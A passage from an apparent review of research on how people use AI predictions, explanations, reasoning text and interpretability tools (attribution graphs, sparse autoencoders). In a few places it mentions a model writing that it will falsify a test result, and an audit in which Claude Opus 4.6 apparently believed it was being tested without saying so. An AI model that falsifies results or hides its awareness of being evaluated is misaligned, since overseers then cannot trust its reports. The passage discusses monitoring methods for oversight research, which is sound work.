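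The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. High-confidence predictions that a condition was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

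To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the cases that the same radiologist had assessed both with and without the AI. They fitted an equation much like the one above:

$$\text{log-odds with AI}=b\,\ell_A+d\,\ell_H$$

An ideal reader would have $b=d=1$, with $\ell_A$ containing only what the AI adds to her own reading. The best-fitting version had $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight. In that version, they also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen in the image, ignoring the overlap between the two.

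Underweighting the AI can't explain the harm on its own. A radiologist who only underweights it still moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, which is better than ignoring it. She can move in the wrong direction if she ignores the overlap between the AI's information and her own. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts the probability at 60% after seeing an X-ray. The AI usually gives about 60% for images that look like this to her, but this time it gives 30%. If she treats that as independent evidence, she raises her estimate, because 30% is above 15%. But 30% is low for an image like this, so she should lower her estimate.

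The researchers estimate that the two ways of reading the AI's prediction pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the prediction did increase the radiologists' error. This is good evidence of double counting, though the researchers hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis and had to infer what each radiologist saw in the image from the probabilities she reported. The researchers calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

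### Giving up "I don't know"

The radiologists and the ChatBench workers gave the AI too little weight, but people can also give it far too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong.

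In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The last three experiments tested whether money would help. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, payment had no clear effect on how often people declined, perhaps because the instructions mentioned it only once. In the fourth and fifth, people saw a reminder of the payment at every question. Participants in the fourth chose whether to ask the AI, while in the fifth its answer appeared automatically.

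| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined (AI on request) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct (AI on request) | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined (AI automatic) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct (AI automatic) | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Paying people made them ask the AI less often and get more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the paid group with automatic advice would have lost an average of about 39 cents per person, compared with about 4 cents for the paid group without AI. Declining every question would have avoided any loss.

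People without the AI got about 27% of the questions right, so many of those who followed it must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't compare anyone with a Bayesian standard. A participant who expected the AI to be right about films most of the time acted reasonably when she repeated its answer, because the payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure. She was wrong about how reliable the AI was on such obscure details, but the experiment doesn't show that she combined the evidence badly given what she believed.

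Higher pay also reduced overreliance in the maze studies, so people seem to rely on AI less when more money is at stake. But higher pay didn't reduce double counting in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, where effort wasn't the main problem. People who haven't noticed that two sources overlap won't correct for it by working harder at the same calculation.

### Do people count explanations twice?

All of these studies tested predictions, advice or numerical estimates, so applying them to explanations is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If a method computes an explanation from a prediction and inputs the user has already seen, the explanation overlaps completely with what she has, so an ideal user gains nothing from it. A real user might still treat it as further support. The loan officer could count the steady job once when she reads the application, again when the model predicts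 repayment, and a third time when the explanation highlights the job. Her odds would then be 27 to 1 (96%) instead of 3 to 1 (75%).

In an investment game run by Bauer and colleagues, investors overruled a model's predictions because of a trait the model had already taken into account. This is the nearest thing to an example of double counting, but the researchers didn't test for it, and the investors may simply have trusted their own suspicions more than the model.

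An explanation could also have the opposite effect by showing people where the AI's information overlaps with their own. If a heat map shows that the AI relied on the same shadow a radiologist noticed, she has a reason not to treat its prediction as a second opinion. She has a reason to give the prediction more weight if the map highlights a part of the lung she hadn't looked at. Enke and Zimmermann's participants did much better once the overlap was easy to notice, so explanations might help in this way, but none of these studies compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the prediction.

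To test directly whether people count the same facts twice, researchers could show them the inputs and the prediction, ask for a probability, then show them the explanation and ask again. People who became more confident might be double counting, or they might have overlooked the highlighted fact the first time and be right to change their minds. Researchers could separate these possibilities by having everyone write down the important facts before giving their first answer. They could also tell half the participants that the explanation contains nothing they haven't already seen. If that reminder removed the extra confidence, it probably came from double counting.

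## Reading the reasoning and internal workings of large models

Most of the explanations in these experiments contained a few numbers, rules or highlighted words, but a large language model computes with billions of numbers. Someone who wants to know how it reached an answer can read the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, or use special tools to examine the model's internal activity. The text is easy to read but may give a wrong idea of how the model works. The internal activity is closer to the mechanism, but nobody could read all of it.

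### Which sentences mattered

When a model reasons in text, each new sentence depends on the question and on what the model has already written, so the text is part of the computation as well as an account of it. Readers naturally assume they can tell which earlier sentences led to a later one, and *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether they can.

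They used texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving 15 school arithmetic problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted it, kept everything else and had the model write the later sentence again. Let $T$ be everything before the target sentence, $T_{-c}$ the same text without sentence $c$, and $f(T)$ the sentence that the model writes after $T$. Sentence $c$ influenced the target if

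$$f(T)\not\approx f(T_{-c})$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two results differ in meaning. The researchers turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could change the sentence. A second language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or less counted as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers dropped everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the second model every time.

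Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. That is the score of someone who knows about one answer in twenty and guesses the rest. Nobody scored above 48%. People spent 52 seconds on a question on average and could earn bonuses, but those who took longer did no better, and neither did people with technical degrees. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which 25 questions can't produce.)

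The result matters because people often read reasoning text to find out what a conclusion depends on. Suppose a model's reasoning about a loan application includes the applicant's postcode, then her income, and ends with a recommendation to refuse. A supervisor can see the postcode in the text but needs to know whether the recommendation would have changed without it. The participants could hardly make this kind of judgement.

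The average combines very different scores: people scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen-3's. The score for Qwen-3 is worse than guessing, so something in its texts drew people to the wrong sentences. Because participants often agreed with one another, the results also depend heavily on which 50 questions the researchers used.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the total distance a runner covers by doing three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well pick the earlier sentence that restates these numbers, but deleting it changes nothing, because the model can still get them from the question. The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts planning what to find first. Someone who missed this could still follow the arithmetic and see why the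 answer is 540 metres. More generally, if a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may change nothing even though the model needs the fact.

The experiment has no human comparison, so it can't establish Levy and colleagues' conclusion that these models use language under very different rules from people. We don't know how well readers would do with a person's written reasoning, and researchers can't rerun a person's thinking with one sentence deleted. Reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring despite the low score. If a model writes that it will falsify a test result, a supervisor has good reason to step in, even without knowing which earlier sentence led to that one.

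### Finding mistakes in six formats

People can also read reasoning text as an argument and check whether it is sound. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of the text affects how well people do this. The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in classes at their university. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the texts.

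Each participant looked for errors in one problem, which appeared in all six formats. A false alarm means reporting an error in a text that has none.

| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms | Planted errors located | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
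| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain reasoning better. The preference is slight, since 13 people chose the plan format and 11 chose plain reasoning. The difference in false alarms is also small and could easily be chance. The percentages fit five false alarms in 26 correct texts for the plan format and two in 26 for plain reasoning.

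The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance. But people also located 90.5% of the errors in texts divided into subproblems, so the gap doesn't show that structure in general makes errors harder to locate. More people picked that format than any other as the best for locating errors, and its result was close to the best. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could have revealed the error in another.

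Together, the two studies suggest that people can be good at finding a flaw in an argument but very bad at telling how the model produced the argument. People may also be worse at finding flaws outside the experiment, which planted errors one at a time for readers who were looking for them. Zhu and colleagues found that the students they tested judged answers to competition maths problems no better when they could see the model's reasoning.

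### Features and attribution graphs

Tools for exposing internal activity start from the long list of numbers, $x$, that a network computes at each word or piece of a word (a token). Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, many of which match a concept that people can name. It computes feature strengths $h$, uses them to rebuild the original list as $\hat x$, and learns by minimising

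$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The result is easier to read than the raw numbers, but still long. If 100 features are active at each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 feature strengths. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, put the total for even a short transcript at thousands to millions.

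An attribution graph also shows how the features affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder to build a stand-in for the model, in which the influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. As in the apartment model, each contribution is a value times a coefficient. But the apartment model needed only one table, with eight features, while a graph needs a table for every feature in it.

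In one example, a model completes the acronym for a fictional National Digital Analytics Group. The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features that promote the letters D, A and G, which in turn activate a feature that promotes "DAG". The graph is easy to follow only because the researchers simplified it first.

Even for short prompts, a full graph can have millions of connections. The researchers' pruning procedure typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once", so they group related features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), citing Anthropic's companion paper, report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take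 a researcher one to two hours. Checking 10,000 connections at one second each would take nearly three hours, so even a careful expert must skip most of the graph.

Even a reader who absorbed the whole graph would not understand everything the model did. The graph leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another. It also contains error terms, which correct for differences between the stand-in and the real model without explaining them. Without such corrections, the largest stand-in for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

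### An audit with a simulated reader

Guo and colleagues tried to measure how much of this kind of information a reader uses. They trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data that didn't. The reader saw an input and the one to five sparse autoencoder features most important for it, and had to decide which kind of network she was looking at.

By the rational benchmark, the information in the explanation levels off at three features, when an ideal reader could get nearly all the available accuracy from the features alone. But the measured gain in accuracy was 0 percentage points with one or two features, 2 with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. Because the fourth and fifth features added almost no information, readers who gained from them had probably failed to use everything in the first three.

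However, the researchers prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to make the decisions instead of people. The results are therefore evidence about how well Qwen3-14B uses feature descriptions, and human auditors could do better or worse. The design is still useful because researchers could repeat it with people.

Controlled studies of people using these tools are very rare. Levy and colleagues describe their study as the first evidence that people systematically misinterpret reasoning text. Lim and colleagues list 25 methods of producing or organising such text. The developers of nearly all of them measured the accuracy of the model's answers rather than how well people could use the text. Developers of attribution graphs usually test a graph by changing a feature inside the model and checking whether the effect matches what the graph predicts, which shows whether the graph is faithful but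 not whether anyone understands it.

The same interventions would be a good way to test readers' understanding. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths. Some estimate the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. A study could show participants either the graph or only some of the model's answers, then ask them to predict the effect of such a change. The test would also reveal where the graph itself fails to predict the model's behavior. For example, reversing the features for the final 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 for the last digit and answer 92, but it answered 91.

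### Letting software do the reading

If graphs are too large for people to read, perhaps software should analyze them and summarize the results. In 2025, though, Ameisen and colleagues found that human labels for features were more reliable than automatic ones, and that none of the automatic grouping methods they tried covered every case they needed. Later work has strengthened the case for automated analysis.

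Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini short descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to sort them into named groups. This cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. They tested this method on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model being studied has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. GPT-5 mini found a group for the middle step in 97 cases. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last case the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, so the groups contributed to the model's answers.

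Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, instead use fixed rules to sort features into groups, according to how each feature responds to several related prompts. To test whether the groups could be used to change the model's answer, they took questions about other states, suppressed the features for each state and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The answer switched to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the rule-based groups, 38 with groups that people had labelled for the Dallas graph, and none with random features. Software therefore did about as well as people on this task. In a similar test on painters' first names, the switch worked only 19% of the time.

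Other tools skip the graph and translate a model's internal activity directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods. The descriptions are about as easy to read as an explanation can be, and they contained information that a person looking only at the model's output would have missed.

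### What a summary leaves out

A summary suits some purposes better than others. People had reduced the Dallas graph to 21 features in five groups, out of 1,182 features in Birardi and Paulo's version. By one measure, only 30% of the influence running from the question to the answer passed through those groups, but they were enough to switch the answer for 38 of 49 states. A reader can therefore safely ignore the rest of the graph when checking whether the model thought of Texas, but not when checking whether anything else affected the answer, because the other 70% of the influence lies outside the summary.

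Der and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. They averaged a model's internal activity over a whole turn of conversation before extracting features, which leaves far fewer features to read. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often preserved specific words. An auditor would therefore want averaged features when looking for a general tendency and ordinary ones when looking for a particular name or instruction.

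Summaries can also be too coarse. On arithmetic questions, Patel and colleagues' labels left out structure that researchers already knew was there. An auditor who read those labels carefully would learn that the model was doing arithmetic, but not that it was using an unusual method.

Software also has to select which graphs a person sees. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. Two were interesting. In one, the model under study seemed to be planning to name a river before the text had mentioned any water. This method is sensible for finding good examples but would be poor for ruling out bad ones, since nobody looked at the other 990 graphs.

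### Who checks the summary

Most of this work uses another language model for checking. Patel and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick out a group's features from its description. Groups made from the 50 most influential features scored 81%, compared with 67% for groups made by people. This test may be unfair to people, who sometimes group features for reasons that a general description would hide. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included in a group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because it was also responding to Jordan's name. That was the right choice for the graph, but it would make the group harder to recognise.

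An automatic check can also miss what the summariser missed. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, imagine a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the summariser will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom". That description will get a perfect score, because the test examples come from the same data, but a reader who fully understood it would still be wrong about when the feature responds. When they informally checked some of their own features, about half the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

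People may also misread descriptions that translate a model's activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training rewards descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the original numbers, and doesn't explicitly reward them for being faithful or readable. That network might pick up information from wording that a person would read differently, just as readers of reasoning text misjudged which sentences the model was using. The descriptions did become more informative during training, so they aren't useless, but this risk is a reason to confirm important findings in some other way.

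Approval from a second language model is therefore weak evidence, particularly if the two models are similar. Treating it as independent confirmation is the double-counting mistake. Patel and colleagues got similar results with a different judge, which is reassuring, but changing the model's internal activity or its input is a better test. Dugan and colleagues changed the input by rewriting documents to remove one described feature at a time. The feature's supposed importance correlated with how much the detector's output changed, at 0.36 to 0.81 depending on the detector and the data.

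Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. A manager or regulator who had read only one of the first two papers couldn't have known that it was only partly right.

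Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools for examining the inside of its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

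These decisions make the reader's job more manageable. An investigator who wants to know whether a model realised it was breaking a rule needs much less information than someone trying to understand the whole network. The decisions aren't evidence that people can't absorb explanations, since complete explanations have proved hard to produce.

### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn from a network's internal activity comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games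 and an earlier, weaker version of the network could learn it from examples.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With only four players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice or from differences between the positions. But the result suggests that even the best players in the world could learn something from inside the network.

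Grandmasters read chess positions exceptionally well, with a huge store of familiar chunks, but someone auditing a language model has no comparable store for features and graphs.

She may not need one, because the grandmasters never had to read a feature or a graph. The researchers used AlphaZero's internal activity to choose ordinary chess positions, and the players learned from those. An auditor could similarly study conversations in which a particular feature was active, then predict how the model would behave in new ones. She would have to check her predictions, as the grandmasters did when they compared their moves with AlphaZero's.

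## Whether explanations improve decisions

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions later chose better moves. People who design explanations usually hope to improve decisions too, for example by showing a loan officer what a prediction was based on. More than a hundred experiments have measured how well people make decisions with an AI system's help, and in many of them the system gave explanations.

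### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. Some experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they produced 370 effect sizes. (Guo and colleagues describe these as 370 studies, which makes the evidence sound larger than it is.)

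An effect size puts results from different tasks on one scale. It is roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{average score with AI}-\text{average score in the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of people's scores}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average effect of −0.23. The averages were nearly the same with and without explanations:

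| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

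That advice goes a bit further than the evidence. If we treat the two rows as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in the first comparison runs from about −0.20 to 0.14, which rules out a large average benefit but not a small one. The comparison is also indirect. Measuring how much an explanation improves decisions takes two groups who see the same prediction, only one of which also sees the explanation. The table mostly compares different experiments, with different tasks, models and participants, and their results varied enormously. Explanations could have helped in some tasks and done harm in others, and the average would still be near zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

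People's skill at the task made a much clearer difference. In one set of experiments from the analysis, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to copy the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

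A newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a different result for explanations. It used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI such as language models. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53), and this advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

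Explanations may have improved, since older experiments often used coloured words or bar charts, while a language model can write out an argument for its answer. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as using better models. They also report the link only when comparing people who have AI help with people working alone. People can improve on that measure by copying a better AI more often, whether or not they understand its explanations.

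### When people and the AI are equally good

To test whether explanations do more than get people to follow a model that outperforms them, researchers need a task where always following the model isn't the best policy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had rarely used such a task. They listed eight experiments in which explanations seemed to help, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to answering trivia questions. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together.

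They therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the AI was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and the AI was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and in the review tasks they earned more if they beat the AI.

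The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. This is a demanding baseline, because the probability that an answer is right is the most useful thing an ideal user could be told. Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the system used LIME to highlight the words that had most influenced its answer. Some groups also saw the words that counted against the answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. To check whether poor explanations were to blame for any lack of improvement, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand for another group.

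None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the most influential words. Accuracy wasn't significantly higher with the hand-picked phrases than with the automatic ones.

The averages combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became more sceptical after noticing a few.

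In the LSAT study, the explanations for right answers came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote an equally confident argument for every wrong answer. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants therefore read an argument written to persuade them of it. Those who were persuaded may have absorbed the explanation very well, so the result does not show a failure to understand.

### What random highlights can do

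Explanations made a bigger difference in an experiment where people were very bad at the task. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid workers. The linear model was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct |
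|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the most important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

In Lai and Tan's study, the heatmap added more than ten points. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and estimated a behavioural value of 0.10 for the heatmap (0.07 to 0.13) and 0.08 for the similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11). But Lai and Tan had also tested a heatmap that highlighted random words, and its behavioural value was 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

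A random heatmap contains no information about the review or the model, so most of the real heatmap's benefit could have come from simply having a heatmap, with at most about 0.03 coming from its content. The two estimates are imprecise enough that even this difference could be due to chance.

The likeliest reason is that highlighted words made the model look more trustworthy. If someone follows a share $t$ of a model's answers without being able to tell which ones are right, and the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, she is correct with probability

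$$at+(1-a)(1-t)$$

Participants with the real heatmap followed the model 78.7% of the time. If they had followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored 71.2%, and they scored 72.5%. These figures imply that they followed about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did follow the model significantly more often than people with random highlights (73.4%). The content of the heatmap therefore influenced people somewhat, but mainly by increasing their trust.

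In the formula, each unit increase in how often people follow the model changes their accuracy by $2a-1$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. For this model, following ten more of every hundred answers led to about seven more correct decisions. The extra trust from the heatmap would have gained nothing if the model had been right half the time, and would have made decisions worse if the model had been wrong more often than right.

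Participants also trusted the model more when they were told that it was right about 50% of the time than when they were told nothing about its accuracy, although 50% is no better than chance on this task. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect. People seem to have responded to the presence of a technical detail without working out what it meant, which is a failure of perfect internalisation. If a study had reported only the ten-point gain from the real heatmap, its results would have looked like a success for explanations.

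Random explanations work like a placebo in a drug trial. Comparing them with no explanation measures the effect of having any explanation, and comparing them with real ones measures the effect of the content. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment that allows both comparisons. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed transactions with the raw data alone, with a model's fraud score, or with the score and an explanation. The explanation came from LIME, from TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter (both designed for decision trees), or from a random choice of features.

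The experiment built on *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), in which three experienced analysts used LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter on the fraud-prevention system they already knew. That study measured the speed and accuracy of each decision, which is sensible because an explanation that helps an analyst reach the same decision faster is useful. Both studies had only three analysts, so one person's habits could strongly affect the results of either.

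### When the reader already knows

In their re-analysis, Guo and colleagues also explain why highlighted words did so little for people who judged beer and book reviews. The behavioural values for four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. They found that an ideal user who already had people's unaided answers would gain almost nothing from also seeing the explanations.

This is not surprising given the task. Someone who reads that a beer "smells wonderful" already knows that the reviewer liked the smell. Highlighting "wonderful" shows her which word the model used, but adds hardly anything about whether the review is positive. If an ideal user couldn't have learned much from the highlights, we can't blame human limits when real people didn't either.

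Explanations had much more room to help with the fake hotel reviews, because people's unaided answers contained only about a fifth of the information that an ideal user could have extracted from the text. An explanation could point out, for example, that fake reviews gave few details about locations. According to Guo and colleagues, a small pilot without explanations would have predicted the poor results for beer and book reviews.

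One of the small effects is slight evidence against perfect internalisation, since extra information should never make an ideal user worse. People who saw highlights for both sides of a beer review scored about two points lower than those who saw only the answer and confidence (an interval of one to three points). But the loss is small, and this was one of eight comparisons.

### Explanations that people can check

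The clearest recent benefit comes from explanations written by a language model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, who were paid for each correct answer. The students looked for the missing panel of a visual pattern in two experiments and answered LSAT questions in the third.

In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answers each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

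The second puzzle experiment compared different kinds of help, with 20 students in each group. Each student did ten puzzles, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Students who read a fluent explanation corrected 13 of the AI's 80 errors (16.2%), while students who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). This is weaker evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes than it seems, because the differences between the four AI-assisted groups could have been chance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so one group may have had errors that were easier to spot. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the AI-assisted groups.

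The results for LSAT questions were very different. The AI again answered about six in ten questions correctly, and each group again had 20 students.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
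| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Extra trust can't explain the last row, because students who read the AI's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much better they did than students working alone.

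A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a written argument about a written question step by step, much as people in the maze studies could follow a highlighted path. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to turn the words back into shapes and compare them with the picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they point out that the AI systems and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments. Another difference is that the probabilities were less useful for LSAT questions, because the AI was often very confident in its wrong answers.

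The result needs repeating with more people. The paper reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. In an earlier experiment, undergraduates judged answers to competition maths problems no better after reading a model's reasoning, so being able to follow an argument in words isn't always enough.

The result also isn't evidence that students understood how the AI reached its answers, since they only had to notice when a step in its argument didn't follow.

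### Sorting the null results

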